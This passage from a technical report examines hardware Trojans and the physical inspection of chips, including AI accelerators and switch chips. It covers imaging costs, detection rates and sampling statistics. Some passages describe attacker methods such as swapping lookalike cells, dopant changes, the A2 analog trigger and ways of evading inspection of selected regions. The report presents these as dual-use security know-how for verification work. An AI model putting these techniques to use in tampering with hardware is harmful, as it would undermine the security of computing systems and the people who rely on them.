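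Nobody manufactured these processors, so the researchers checked them in simulation and judged their appearance from existing images of the same cell types. The evidence that the changes would go unnoticed is weaker for the 65 nm version than for the 28 nm one, because the 65 nm library has no pair with a score of 1. If the program missed each exchange half the time, independently of the others, it would miss all three only one time in eight.

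The Trojan is also always active, so it would be noticed as soon as an ordinary program tried something forbidden and succeeded. A version that waited for a secret trigger would need many more cells to be exchanged, which would give an inspector more chances to find an exchanged cell.

### Changed doping

An attacker can also alter a transistor without changing any of its shapes. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed that changing only the type of doping in parts of a gate can fix its output at a constant value. The metal, the polysilicon, the outlines of the transistors and the wells (the larger doped regions in which the transistors sit) all stay the same.

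The main example in "Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans" is a random number generator based on one in Intel's processors. It produces 128-bit numbers for uses such as secret keys. In the altered design, most of the internal values that determine each number are constants known to the attacker, who can choose how many unpredictable bits remain. The output still passes the generator's built-in self-test and NIST's standard statistical tests.

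Becker and colleagues argued that comparing SEM images with the layout would not normally reveal such a change. They said a dedicated setup might identify the doping type, but thought this impractical for a design with millions of small transistors.

A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that an ordinary SEM can reveal the difference. Their 180 nm chip contained cells whose function depends only on doping, a design meant to frustrate reverse engineering. After they polished the chip down to the contacts, the cells were hard to tell apart under an optical microscope, but in the SEM images some contacts were bright and others dark.

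The effect is called passive voltage contrast. Sugawara and colleagues explain it in their conference slides:

1. At a suitable beam voltage, the beam knocks more electrons out of the surface than it delivers, so the surface becomes positively charged.
2. A contact connected to a large conductive region can draw replacement electrons from it, so its voltage stays low.
3. A contact connected to a small, isolated region cannot, so its voltage rises and pulls some of the escaping electrons back.
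4. Fewer electrons from that contact reach the detector, and it looks darker.

The size of the connected region depends on the type of doping at the contact and in the well around it. Each of the four combinations had its own brightness at magnifications of 6,000 and above.

### The cost of checking doping across a die

The contrast depends on magnification. At 400 times or less, Sugawara and colleagues could not distinguish any of the four combinations. At 1,500 times, they could distinguish one from the other three. Distinguishing all four took four times that magnification, and therefore 16 times as many images. The estimate that the contact layer costs 16 times as much to image as a metal layer comes from this ratio. It is an upper limit, because 1,500 times is enough to detect some changes.

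According to the slides, imaging a small encryption circuit of about 15,000 gates would take an estimated 77 images at 1,500× magnification and about 1,230 at 6,000×. A large processor has thousands of times as many gates, although smaller gates take up less of each image.

Preparing the sample is also difficult, because the laboratory has to expose the contacts evenly across the die and keep the charging uniform. Uneven charging would also change the contacts' brightness. Sugawara and colleagues worked on a regular array of test cells at 180 nm. Working from the front of a 45 nm chip, Patel and colleagues could not cleanly expose even the vias just above the lowest metal layer. Dorschel and colleagues left uniform images of doping across a whole die out of their study because they expect them to be costly and hard to achieve.

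Working from the back may be easier, since Principe and colleagues could distinguish the two kinds of doped silicon in images from that side. *Plasma FIB Deprocessing of Integrated Circuits from the Backside* reports that secondary electrons at 5 kV showed doping contrast on an Opteron processor, while an early view of deeper layers required a second scan with a backscatter detector at 30 kV.

Voltage contrast from the back can show the wells on 10 nm chips, according to the magazine EDFA (2025). The alteration that Becker and colleagues describe leaves the wells unchanged, so to find it, the images must also show the doping of the transistors themselves. The laboratory has to take these images before it etches the silicon away.

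A buyer can reduce the cost by limiting the check to the most sensitive circuits, such as the random number generator.

### Small analog Trojans

Yang and colleagues built a Trojan, A2, that needs as little as one added gate, and had a processor containing it manufactured. A2 stores a little electric charge each time a chosen wire switches. In normal use, the wire switches rarely and the charge leaks away. A program written by the attacker can switch the wire fast enough for the charge to build up. The Trojan then changes one stored bit, which gives the program full privileges.

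The Trojan is very hard to find by testing. The researchers ran five ordinary programs at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C, and none triggered it. They estimate that it draws at most 0.5 microwatts, while the processor's measured power consumption varied by up to 3 microwatts in either direction.

Yang and colleagues also doubt that an SEM would help, because the added gate, one among about 100,000, looks "almost identical to all the other gates". Their doubt is reasonable if the analyst has no reference, but an analyst with the layout file can spot an added gate by its position, as Puschner and colleagues did with all 16 added cells. Nobody has measured the detection rate for A2, but it should be easier to find than a swap of lookalike cells.

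Yang and colleagues point out that doping changes are harder to see than A2, but ordinary tests are more likely to expose them because an attacker who can only modify existing gates has difficulty building a sophisticated trigger. A2's added circuitry allows it to go undetected in tests, but that circuitry is visible.

### Can a careful layout keep added circuits out?

An attacker who adds a circuit needs room for it and a route to the wire it is meant to affect. Cells typically occupy only 60% to 80% of the space available to them, because packing them more densely would overcrowd the wiring. Designers can try to leave less room. Trippel and colleagues analyzed more than 60 layouts of a processor and two accelerators, protected by various published methods. Some methods had no effect, and the effective ones still left tens to thousands of ways to insert a given Trojan.

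*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which four teams, with 23 designers in total, tried to protect the layouts of six encryption and hashing circuits while a red team of three experts tried to insert 36 hardware Trojans. The contest used a 7 nm process design kit made for universities, so it produced no chips.

The defenders shrank the layouts, filled gaps with extra working cells and shifted cells to break up the remaining space. The red team used the software functions that designers use for late corrections. In its most aggressive mode, the software could remove unnecessary cells, shrink oversized ones and move others to make room.

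The aggressive mode inserted every Trojan into every protected layout, but most of the results broke manufacturing rules or made the circuit too slow. Knechtel and colleagues examined the 108 combinations of Trojan and layout for the three best defending teams. Only one was free of violations with the methods used in the contest, but 18 were with improved methods developed afterward, which took only tens of minutes of computing per attempt.

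The other 90 layouts still broke manufacturing rules, averaging 7 to 35 violations each, depending on the defending team. An attacker would have to correct these by hand before the foundry's deadline. A dense layout therefore makes an attack slower and riskier, but does not rule it out.

The contest rules banned filler and spare cells, which real chips contain and an attacker can easily replace, so a real attack could be easier. The defenders also had to protect every circuit without knowing which Trojans to expect. However, the red team received the timing limits and a list of the registers that held sensitive data, which a real attacker might have to work out from the layout.

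The contest did not measure whether an inspector would find the Trojans in a finished chip. A dense layout probably also makes them easier to find, because an attacker who has to move and shrink existing cells makes the chip differ from the layout file in many places. The contest covered only added circuits, not exchanged cells or changed doping, which need no extra room.

### Design choices that make inspection easier

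The defense against lookalike cells with the least overhead is to leave them out of the design. Dorschel and colleagues set their design software to avoid the nine cell types that make up the five identical-looking pairs at 28 nm. The resulting circuit was 0.013% larger, and the effects on timing and power were below 0.05%. An attacker can still take the excluded cells from the foundry's library, but a swap would be visible in the images because no cell in the design looks like them.

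A designer who has the foundry's cell drawings can calculate the similarity scores without photographing a chip, and needs to do so only once per library. Library makers could solve the problem for all their customers by giving each cell type a unique via pattern.

Designers can also protect the most sensitive wires by surrounding them with guard wires, as Trippel and colleagues do in *T-TER* (2019). An attacker then cannot connect anything to the sensitive wires without cutting or moving a guard wire. This adds about 1% overhead in their tests. Designers can check the guard wires electrically by sending a pulse down each one and timing its reflections, which change if someone has altered the wire. The method is meant to block added circuits such as A2 and does not prevent exchanges of existing cells.

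A buyer of finished chips cannot make these choices but can ask the vendor about them. The most useful information is a list of the lookalike pairs in the cell library and where the design uses them. For the 28 nm chip, the list would contain 9,631 positions. If the laboratory had a method to tell the cells apart, it could check every position in about 13 hours at five seconds each. Without such a method, it should report these cells as not verified.

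### Adding layers and electrical tests

Photographing the wiring layers and using voltage-contrast imaging would reveal some of these alterations. Each takes more preparation and microscope time, so the buyer should choose them according to which attacks seem most likely.

Electrical tests can reveal changes that leave no visible trace. A gate with a constant output, or an always-active exchange like the one in the Ibex processor, may cause a wrong result in an ordinary functional test. The laboratory should therefore run electrical tests on each part before opening it. The images are still needed, because even a Trojan without a trigger can pass tests that check the wrong property, as the altered random number generator shows.

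Measuring power consumption can also detect a Trojan, but according to Becker and colleagues, only if the Trojan is at least about a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the size of the design. Two exchanged cells among 1.5 million are far below that limit.

Dorschel and colleagues recommend an order of priority for chips that need high assurance. The design house should first control access to the layout file and protect it in transit, then exclude lookalike cells. Electrical tests should be routine. SEM inspection of the cells comes next, where the risk justifies its cost, followed by doping images for the most sensitive designs.

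## Applying the method to AI accelerators and switch chips

In their four-chip experiment, Puschner and colleagues examined areas of at most about two square millimeters. A current AI accelerator has two main dies of around 800 square millimeters each, made in a much finer process and surrounded by smaller dies and stacks of memory. A laboratory would follow the same steps, but imaging would take far longer, the software would raise many more false alarms, and parts of the circuit would be harder to reach.

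### Two current devices

Rubin is NVIDIA's current data-center accelerator. NVIDIA describes two compute dies, each as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, joined by a fast link inside one package. It has 336 billion transistors and up to 288 GB of HBM4, a high-bandwidth memory built as stacks of 12 dies. NVIDIA's description does not give the compute dies' area or manufacturing process. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* puts each compute die at around 800 square millimeters, which is plausible because the limit for one exposure is about 858.

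*Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes NVIDIA's Rubin accelerator as made on a 3 nm process, with eight memory stacks and separate input and output chiplets, which are small dies that share a package with others. One chiplet connects the accelerator to a processor, and a larger one connects it to other accelerators. Before the launch, Notebookcheck reported that NVIDIA would use TSMC's N3P process and CoWoS-L packaging. In CoWoS-L, the dies sit side by side on an interposer, a thin wiring layer with small embedded silicon bridges.

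If each memory stack also has a base die with control logic, the package contains 104 dies in its memory stacks, two compute dies and at least two chiplets. An analyst asked to check "the chip" therefore has to choose among more than 100 dies.

Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 is an Ethernet switch chip that carries 102.4 terabits per second. According to The Next Platform's *The AI Datacenter Is Ravenous For 102.4 Tb/sec Ethernet Switch ASICs*, a central die processes the packets, and chiplets around it drive the high-speed links. Broadcom confirmed to the outlet that all these dies use a 3 nm process.

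| | NVIDIA Rubin | Broadcom Tomahawk 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Main dies | Two, about 800 mm² each | One, area not stated |
| Chiplets | At least two | Four in the version with 512 links |
| Process | 3 nm | 3 nm |
| Memory stacks | Eight, each with 12 memory dies | None mentioned |
| Interposer | CoWoS-L, as reported before launch | Not stated |

Older and simpler switch chips are easier to examine. Broadcom's previous model, Tomahawk 5, is a single 5 nm die. Its product manager says in Gazettabyte's *Broadcom samples the first 51.2-terabit switch chip* that the die is smaller than the exposure limit. Chu and colleagues report that the NVLink 6 switch, which connects the accelerators within a Rubin rack, is also a single die.

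### Imaging time for a full-size die

Puschner and colleagues took about 36 hours to image 0.962 square millimeters of their 28 nm chip. At that rate, one layer of an 800 square millimeter die would take:

800 ÷ 0.962 × 36 hours ≈ 29,900 hours, or about 3.4 years

The number of pixels gives a more general estimate of imaging time. At 5 nm per pixel, the die contains 32 trillion pixels. A single beam that spends 1 µs on each would take about 370 days, not counting tile overlap or stage movement. The images would fill 32 terabytes at one byte per pixel.

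The table shows how the time changes with dwell time and number of beams. The last two rows scale up the rates for ZEISS's 91-beam microscope and its 331-beam prototype.

| Setup | Pixel size | Time for one layer of 800 mm² |
|---|---:|---:|
| One beam, rate of the 28 nm experiment | Not applicable | 3.4 years |
| One beam, 1 µs per pixel | 5 nm | 370 days |
| One beam, 0.1 µs per pixel | 5 nm | 37 days |
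| 91 beams, 1 µs per pixel | 5 nm | 4.1 days |
| 91 beams, manufacturer's rate | 3.5 nm | 1 day |
| 331 beams, prototype's rate | 5 nm | 3.1 hours |

Shortening the dwell time makes the images noisier. At a beam current of 0.1 nanoamperes, the number of electrons per pixel varies randomly by about 13% at 0.1 µs, compared with 4% at 1 µs. Adding beams avoids this problem but lowers image quality, as described earlier.

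A full analysis also covers many layers. Ahmad and Wagner's measurements of the wiring in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor allow a rough estimate of the extra time this takes. The pitch grows from 32.5 nm in the lowest metal layer to 44 nm in the fourth. It is about 81 nm in the next three layers, 128 nm in the four after that and 148 nm in the one above. The top two layers are so coarse that they add almost no time.

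If the laboratory widens its pixels in proportion to the pitch, each layer's imaging time is inversely proportional to the square of its pitch. All 14 metal layers together then take about 3.7 times as long as the lowest one. Imaging each via layer as finely as the denser of its two neighboring metal layers would add another 3.7 times the lowest metal layer's imaging time, and the transistor layer would add 1, for a total of about 8.5.

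Imaging an 800 square millimeter die with this wiring at 1 µs per pixel would take 8.6 years with one beam, or 34 days with 91 beams. Rubin has two such dies. Imaging time alone rules out a full analysis with one ordinary microscope, but a laboratory with a multi-beam instrument could finish the scan. It would still have to show that images taken this way are sharp enough to tell the cells apart.

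### The number of flags

At the false-alarm rate of the 28 nm experiment, the software would raise about 245,000 false alarms on a die with a billion cells. Checking them at one minute each would take one person roughly 4,100 hours, or two years of work. If the die contained three altered cells and the software found them all, only one alarm in about 82,000 would be real.

A billion cells is a conservative assumption. At the density of the 28 nm chip, 800 square millimeters of logic would hold 1.2 billion cells, and cells in a 3 nm process are much smaller. However, memory takes up part of any large processor, and the cell comparison does not apply to it.

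Better software would reduce the work. The via-position method that Dorschel and colleagues tested lowers the 28 nm rate to about 74,000 false alarms per billion cells, but checking them would still take more than 1,200 hours.

Imaging a second die could help much more. If false alarms occurred independently on each die at the original rate, only about 60 cells in a billion would be falsely flagged on both. The real number would be higher, because some false alarms come from the method itself, such as a poor template for a rare cell type, and recur on every die. The laboratory would also have to image twice as much silicon, and if it kept only the flags shared by both dies, it would miss any alteration present on just one.

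Puschner and colleagues conclude in their slides that detection scales to large chips if the images are good enough. The computing time is manageable. Their software took about four hours for the 28 nm chip, so an 800 square millimeter die would take about 140 days on the same equipment, and a laboratory could shorten this by dividing the work among many computers. But good images are harder to obtain from newer chips.

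### Thinner layers and new transistors

Front-side delayering failed at the lowest via layer of the 45 nm chip. Newer processes pack their lowest layers more tightly, so they leave even less room for error.

The problem is worse on larger dies. *Physical Assurance for Heterogeneous Integration* (Xi, Khan and colleagues) states that preparing a thinned die for Trojan Scanner requires a polished surface that varies by less than 100 nm. On a square die of 800 square millimeters, which is about 28 mm across, a tilt of 0.0002 degrees uses up that allowance. The laboratory could cut the die into pieces and prepare each one separately, but it would lose a strip of circuit at every cut.

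The transistors have also changed, from flat at 28 nm to upright fins in the 7 nm-class chips that Ahmad and Wagner examined. Their measurements for SMIC's N+3 imply a fin about 5 nm wide and 50 nm tall. At 5 nm per pixel, such a fin is one pixel wide, so a scan planned for wires will not show its shape. An analyst can still identify many cells by their contacts, as in the 28 nm experiment, but would miss changes to the fins. Each transistor in the N+3 cells has two fins. If one were missing, the transistor would still switch, but with roughly half the current, which might cause errors only at high speed or low voltage.

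The next transistor design, called gate-all-around, replaces the fins with a stack of thin horizontal silicon sheets, each surrounded by the gate. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* reports that AMD uses this design in the MI455X's compute dies, which TSMC makes in its 2 nm process. An image from above or below shows the outline of the stack but not the number or thickness of the sheets. An analyst can count and measure the sheets in a cross-section, but a cross-section covers very few transistors.

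If cells also look more alike on newer chips, as Dorschel and colleagues expect, the detection rate for all of them may be lower than the rate measured at 28 nm, even with equally sharp images.

### Power wiring on the back and bonded dies

Backside thinning works because the underside of a conventional die is plain silicon. Intel's 18A process puts the power wiring there instead. A laboratory examining such a die from the back has to remove this metal layer by layer before it can see the transistors. It cannot simply dissolve silicon down to an oxide layer, and it has two sets of wiring to examine instead of one.

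Stacked dies create a different obstacle. Tom's Hardware reports that the MI455X has four compute dies on top of each of two larger dies, which hold cache memory and internal connections. ServeTheHome reports that the larger dies use TSMC's N3P process, so each stack combines two generations of transistors. The package also has two input/output dies and 12 stacks of HBM4.

AMD joins the compute dies to those below by hybrid bonding, which fuses copper pads and the surrounding insulation directly, without solder. Hybrid-bonded dies cannot be separated as easily as soldered ones, which come apart when the solder is melted. The practical method is to remove the upper die layer by layer, photographing it along the way, and then continue into the lower one. Any unevenness carries over from one die to the next. With a second accelerator, the laboratory could instead examine the lower die separately,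 after quickly grinding away the upper one.

Even opening the package takes more work. Chu and colleagues describe a Rubin package with a two-part lid, a stiffening frame, and a gold coating that protects the lid from the liquid metal used for cooling. The laboratory has to clean off the liquid metal and remove the lid without cracking the dies, which may be under mechanical stress because such a large package tends to warp.

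A package with many dies also has more suppliers. Xi and colleagues warn that a chiplet supplier could deliver an altered die and that a packaging company could add a component. The analyst needs a list of every die that belongs in the package to find an added or substituted one, and a separate reference for each die to check its circuits.

### What laboratories have shown on advanced nodes

Public research lags well behind the chips in data centers. Karadağ and colleagues found that most papers on recovering circuits from chips covered processes from 180 to 28 nm, which manufacturers introduced between 1999 and 2010. Four papers addressed fin transistors, and none addressed gate-all-around transistors. The researchers conclude that nobody can properly verify chips made on current nodes.

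This conclusion may be too strong if it is meant to cover secret work. The survey covers only peer-reviewed publications, leaves out most research on Trojans, and found 39 papers that did not disclose the node. Karadağ and colleagues say the cost of the equipment limits practical use mostly to national security and supply-chain assurance, where laboratories have little reason to publish. A government laboratory may well be ahead of the published research, but an outside buyer cannot assume that it is.

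Commercial laboratories can examine advanced chips. TechInsights' *Broadcom BCM78900 StrataXGS Tomahawk 5 Ethernet Switch TSMC N5 HPC FinFET Process* announces a floor plan analysis of the 5 nm switch die. Ahmad and Wagner measured the Kirin 9030's transistors and wires and worked out the layout of one of its memory cells. They say their laboratory has also taken apart an optical component for data centers that contains two stacked dies.

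These results identify the process and show how a circuit is built in a few places, but they do not show whether a whole die matches its layout. A floor plan can show that a switch chip has the expected blocks in the expected places. The widest cross-section Ahmad and Wagner describe for the Kirin covers only 4.59 µm. A laboratory can do this work very well without ever having checked a billion cells.

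The public work that comes closest to a full comparison is still incomplete. DiBattista and colleagues delayered a whole 10 nm chip but did not look for alterations. Puschner and colleagues looked for alterations, but only in chips with planar transistors, and at 28 nm they examined less than one square millimeter.

A laboratory that offers a full-die comparison at 5 or 3 nm should therefore produce its own evidence that the method works there. The most convincing evidence would be a blind test like the one at 28 nm, comparing a chip from the 5 or 3 nm process with a secretly altered layout. Testing one square millimeter first would cost much less than imaging the full die and then finding the images inadequate.

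### Checking selected blocks and small support chips

If a full comparison is impractical, a buyer can concentrate on the circuits most useful to an attacker. Imaging one square millimeter with 5 nm pixels at 1 µs per pixel takes about 11 hours per layer on one beam. Scanning all the layers in that area would take about four days for a chip with wiring like the Kirin's. Preparation is also easier because the laboratory has to keep only a small area flat, and a plasma focused ion beam can expose an area of this size.

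Management processors are good candidates because they control other parts of the system. Broadcom says Tomahawk 5 has six Arm processors on the die, which run network-monitoring programs. Other management processors are separate chips. Chu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's BlueField-4 network module carries an AST2600, a small controller from Aspeed. These controllers monitor a server and can restart it or update its firmware, so an altered one could affect the whole machine even if the accelerator is unchanged.

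A separate support chip is also easier to examine than an accelerator. Imaging one layer of a 50-square-millimeter die with a single beam would take about six days at 1 µs per pixel, if 10 nm pixels were fine enough. The laboratory could destroy several of these chips without sacrificing an accelerator. The buyer should first check which support chips its machines contain, because Chu and colleagues expect most of the largest cloud companies to replace the BlueField-4 module with their own hardware.

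Key storage is another sensible part of the chip to inspect. Rubin can keep data encrypted or otherwise protected while a program uses it, so some circuit on the chip has to store and handle the keys. A layout comparison can check that circuit but not the values stored in it. The inspection should also cover the random number generator that supplies new keys.

The external interfaces matter because all data entering or leaving the chip passes through them. In the 512-link version of Tomahawk 6, they occupy four chiplets, which an analyst can examine separately from the main die. But circuits for fast links are largely analog, with custom shapes instead of standard cells, so the detection rates from the four-chip experiment do not apply. The analyst would have to compare the circuits' shapes with the full layout.

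A Broadcom manager told Gazettabyte that both versions of Tomahawk 6 have the same core die and differ only in their chiplets. If the core dies in both versions come from the same masks, the buyer can use an analysis of one as evidence about the design of the other.

Repeated blocks within a chip can also serve as references for one another. Rubin has 224 copies of its main computing block, and if their layouts are identical, an analyst can compare several of them without the layout file. The comparison would expose a change to one of those copies, but not a change that the attacker made to the block before the design software repeated it. Examining one copy would also reveal little about the others. If the attacker altered a single copy, an analyst who picked one at random would have a 1 in 224 chance of choosing it.

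### An attacker who knows the chosen regions

A well-informed attacker can evade an inspection limited to certain blocks. Suppose a laboratory examines every cell in the block that checks firmware signatures. The block sends its result along a wire to the processor that starts the chip. An attacker could leave the block untouched and add a gate farther along the wire that changes "invalid" to "valid" under a secret condition, and the inspected block would still match its layout.

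The attacker could also avoid the block by altering the circuit that loads the firmware after the check, opening a test interface, or copying a key as it travels to the encryption unit. A crowded layout may not prevent this, since the red team in the contest run by Knechtel and colleagues made room for added logic by moving and shrinking existing cells.

Inspectors can make evasion harder by defining the region by function. For the signature check, they would include the wires that carry the result, every gate along those wires, the circuits that can override that result, and the reset and test connections. Inspectors need the netlist to identify these cells, so either the vendor has to help or the laboratory has to recover that part of the circuit. The list can grow quickly because a single security signal may cross several blocks and change layers many times, and the laboratory has to prepare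 and photograph every place it passes through.

The buyer can also choose some regions at random after the chips are manufactured, so that an attacker at the foundry can't know them in advance and can no longer move the Trojan. If the laboratory examines 40 randomly chosen square millimeters of an 800 square millimeter die, it has about a 5% chance of covering any particular spot. That is a weak check for one small Trojan, but it means no part of the die is certain to escape inspection. The laboratory can increase coverage by examining different regions of other dies, as long as the alteration is present on all of them.

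A report on selected regions should state only that the examined blocks matched the reference, not that the whole chip did. That may be enough for a buyer worried mainly about a substituted support chip or an altered controller.

### X-ray and infrared imaging

X-rays and infrared light can show parts of a chip without removing its layers. They are useful for checking packages and large blocks, but they cannot yet replace the electron microscope for comparing every cell of an accelerator.

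An ordinary X-ray image shows all the layers of a package on top of one another. Xi and colleagues consider such images insufficient for packages with several dies and recommend computed tomography, which combines views from many angles into a three-dimensional picture. Ahmad and Wagner used tomography to estimate the dimensions of the memory dies in a Kirin package, which helped them identify the manufacturer's process. A buyer could likewise use it to count the dies in an accelerator and look for an extra one. Xi and colleagues warn that X-rays can corrupt data stored in memory, so a part may need testing after a strong scan before it is used.

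X-ray ptychography offers much finer detail. A narrow, very uniform X-ray beam moves across the sample in overlapping steps, and a detector records the scattering pattern from each spot. Software works out the structure that would produce all the patterns. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional image of the transistors and wires. Such detail still requires a synchrotron, which few laboratories can use for long periods.

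A large die is hard to scan mainly because there is so much to measure. Suppose the transistors and the finest wiring together are 2 µm thick. At 5 nm resolution in all three directions, an 800 square millimeter die contains about 12,800 trillion points, 400 times as many as one electron-microscope image of the same area at the same resolution. To finish in 30 days, the instrument would have to cover about 310 square micrometers per second, through the full depth and from every angle needed. A buyer who is offered such a scan can compare these requirements with the speed and resolution the facility has achieved on a similar chip.

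A small region is more realistic. One square millimeter would take less than an hour at the same speed, or about four days at a hundredth of that speed. The laboratory might still have to remove the die from the package, because solder bumps, memory stacks and the interposer lie in the beam's path. The part would then no longer be usable, but the circuit would remain intact for later examination under an electron microscope.

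Infrared light with a wavelength above about 1.1 µm passes through silicon, so a camera can see the circuit through the back of a die. The smallest distance it can resolve is roughly:

distance = wavelength ÷ (2 × numerical aperture)

The numerical aperture describes the range of angles from which a lens collects light. For a good lens in air with a numerical aperture of 0.85, the formula gives a resolution of about 0.65 µm. In TSMC's N6 process, that distance spans nearly three rows of cells and about 11 gates. A special lens placed directly on the silicon can raise the numerical aperture to around 3 and improve the resolution to about 0.18 µm, which is still three times the gate pitch. A swap of two cells would not show at either resolution.

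Infrared imaging is fast, however. A camera with 2,500 by 2,500 pixels, each covering 0.2 µm of the die, photographs an area half a millimeter square. Without overlap, an 800 square millimeter die would need 3,200 pictures, which would take less than an hour at one second each. A buyer could use such pictures to compare the memory blocks and overall arrangement of many dies.

Infrared inspection is hard to use on accelerators because the light needs a clear path to the circuits. The lid of a Rubin package blocks the light, and removing it may leave the accelerator unfit for service. Bonded dies hide one another's circuits, and power wiring on the back of a die would hide its transistors. Infrared inspection is therefore better suited to small support chips whose makers leave the back of the die exposed, as bunnie did with the Baochip-1x.

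## What a sample of destroyed parts says about the rest

A laboratory that destroys three accelerators obtains direct evidence about only those three. The implications for the thousands still in use depend mainly on how many of them would share an alteration, but also on how the buyer chose the sample and how reliably the laboratory detects alterations.

### How an alteration spreads

A change in the masks, or in the layout file before the foundry makes them, appears on every die made from those masks, so any one part is as informative as any other and a single good analysis may be enough. NSA applies this reasoning in its 2023 guidance for field programmable gate arrays. Even at the highest of its three assurance levels, the comparison of a fully delayered die with its reference "may be limited to a single device". NSA has not published equivalent guidance for AI accelerators, which are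 application-specific chips. For such chips, its *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* lists only the August 2026 threat catalog and practices for the lowest assurance level.

The analysis of one part applies only to dies made with the same masks. A foundry may use several mask sets for a high-volume product, and the laboratory then needs a part from each set. The vendor has to say which parts came from which set, because an attacker who made a second set would copy the identification marks.

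The mask for a small chip also holds many copies of the die. A mask that prints up to 858 square millimeters at once has room for more than a dozen copies of a 50-square-millimeter support chip. If someone altered one of 12 copies on the mask, one die in 12 would contain the change, and a sample of three dies would miss it 77% of the time. Rubin's compute dies are as large as one exposure allows, so each of their masks has room for only one copy.

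An alteration can also be limited to one lot, a group of parts made or delivered together. A foundry employee might process one batch of wafers with a different mask, or a distributor might add a tray of counterfeits to a delivery. Testing parts from other lots would not reveal either problem, so the buyer has to sample each lot.

A single part that somebody swaps on its way to a particular customer is the hardest case, because a random sample will almost certainly miss it. NSA describes threats at its highest level as able to affect only a subset of systems, and delayering one device cannot rule those out. Its guidance therefore also relies on cryptographic device identifiers, package inspection of more parts, and controlled storage.

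### The chance of missing every altered part

Suppose a lot contains N parts, of which K are altered. The laboratory destroys n parts chosen at random and detects every alteration in them. The probability that the sample contains no altered part is given by the hypergeometric formula:

P(miss) = C(N − K, n) ÷ C(N, n)

If five of 100 accelerators are altered and the laboratory examines ten chosen at random, there is a 58% chance that the sample will contain none of the altered ones and the operator will receive a clean report. This probability is C(95, 10)/C(100, 10), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b parts from a.

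When the sample is a small part of the lot, a simpler formula is accurate enough. It uses only f, the altered fraction:

P(miss) ≈ (1 − f)ⁿ

For the same example, this binomial approximation gives 0.95¹⁰, or 60%.

A buyer who has a clean report wants to know how large f could still be. The usual answer is the fraction at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − f)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for f gives the upper bound at 95% confidence:

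f(max) = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The table shows this bound for several sample sizes. The last column assumes that the laboratory recognizes only half of the altered parts it examines.

| Parts examined, all clean | Share that could still be altered | Share if half of altered parts escape detection |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 95% | 100% |
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 90% |
| 10 | 26% | 52% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 19% |
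| 59 | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

If three sampled parts are clean, most of the lot could still be altered. When a sample of 30 or more contains no altered parts, the 95% upper bound on the altered fraction of the lot is approximately three divided by the sample size. Reducing that bound by a factor of ten therefore takes about ten times as many parts.

The exact formula requires a smaller sample for small lots. If ten parts in a delivery of 1,000 were altered, the laboratory would have to examine 258 of them, about a quarter of the delivery, for a 95% chance of including at least one altered part. For a very large lot with the same proportion of altered parts, it would have to examine 299.

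If only one part in a lot of N is altered, the chance that a sample of n parts includes it is n ÷ N. A sample of ten from 10,000 includes it 0.1% of the time. For a 95% chance, the buyer would have to destroy 9,500 parts.

Counterfeit testing uses the same arithmetic with larger samples. In Tehranipoor's slides, if 116 parts pass a detailed external inspection, there is 90% confidence that at most 2% of the lot would fail it. The laboratory opens only three parts. If all three are clean, the same confidence level shows only that at most 54% of the lot is bad inside, so the 2% figure does not apply to the contents of the packages.

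The probability that the lot is clean also depends on how likely an alteration seemed before testing, so it is not the 95% in these bounds. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 1% chance that somebody altered the masks, and the laboratory would detect such a change nine times in ten. One clean die lowers that chance to about 0.1%. If the buyer instead thinks there is a 1% chance that one part in 10,000 was swapped, ten clean dies lower it only to 0.999%.

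### When the laboratory can miss an alteration

The formulas so far assume that the laboratory recognizes every altered part it examines. Its sensitivity, s, is the probability that it does. If misses are independent from part to part, the fraction f becomes f × s:

P(miss) ≈ (1 − f × s)ⁿ

f(max) = [1 − 0.05^(1/n)] ÷ s

A result above 1 means that the sample sets no limit on the share of altered parts. With a sensitivity of 50%, three parts can all test clean even if every part in the lot is altered, because the laboratory would miss all three one time in eight. At the same sensitivity, ruling out an altered share of 1% would take 598 parts instead of 299.

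Sensitivity covers the whole process. Suppose 95% of the relevant area yields usable images, the software flags 90% of the altered parts visible in them, and the inspector correctly confirms 95% of those flags. The sensitivity is then 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 81%. If the laboratory examines only selected blocks, the sensitivity to alterations elsewhere on the die is zero.

Misses are often not independent. An exchange between the lookalike cells that Dorschel and colleagues found, for example, would escape on every die.

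Suppose, as a made-up example, that the masks were changed and there is a 20% chance that the images cannot show the change. If they can, the laboratory has a 90% chance of finding it on each die. Examining one die gives a 72% chance of detection, and examining two gives 79%. Ten dies give just under 80%, and examining more cannot raise the chance above 80%. After the second die, the money would be better spent on a different kind of image.

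### Why 37 of 40 is not a rate per chip

In the four-chip experiment, Puschner and colleagues found 37 of 40 changed cells, or 92.5%. This figure is a proportion of cells, so it can't be used as s, which is a proportion of parts.

The software's sensitivity for a altered part can be higher or lower than its detection rate for individual exchanged cells. If a Trojan consists of three exchanged cells and the software finds each with an independent probability of 92.5%, it will find at least one of them 99.96% of the time. If the cells were exchanged for identical-looking ones, the software will find none of them, and its sensitivity for that part is zero.

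The detection rate per chip is not a usable figure either. The team found real changes on all four chips, but with so few chips the true rate could be as low as 47% at 95% confidence. The task was also easier than finding a small Trojan, because each chip had ten changes and finding any one of them was enough to show that the chip had been altered. The team examined only one chip per process, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often preparation fails.

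To claim a sensitivity of 95%, a laboratory would need to examine 59 dies with realistic Trojans and identify all of them. The calculation is the same as for clean parts, with detected Trojans in place of clean results. Few laboratories could afford this. A cheaper test compares one set of images with 59 altered copies of the layout file, each with a different small Trojan. This tests the comparison step well, but it tests the preparation and imaging only once. Each kind of alteration also needs its own value of s.

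### Drawing the sample

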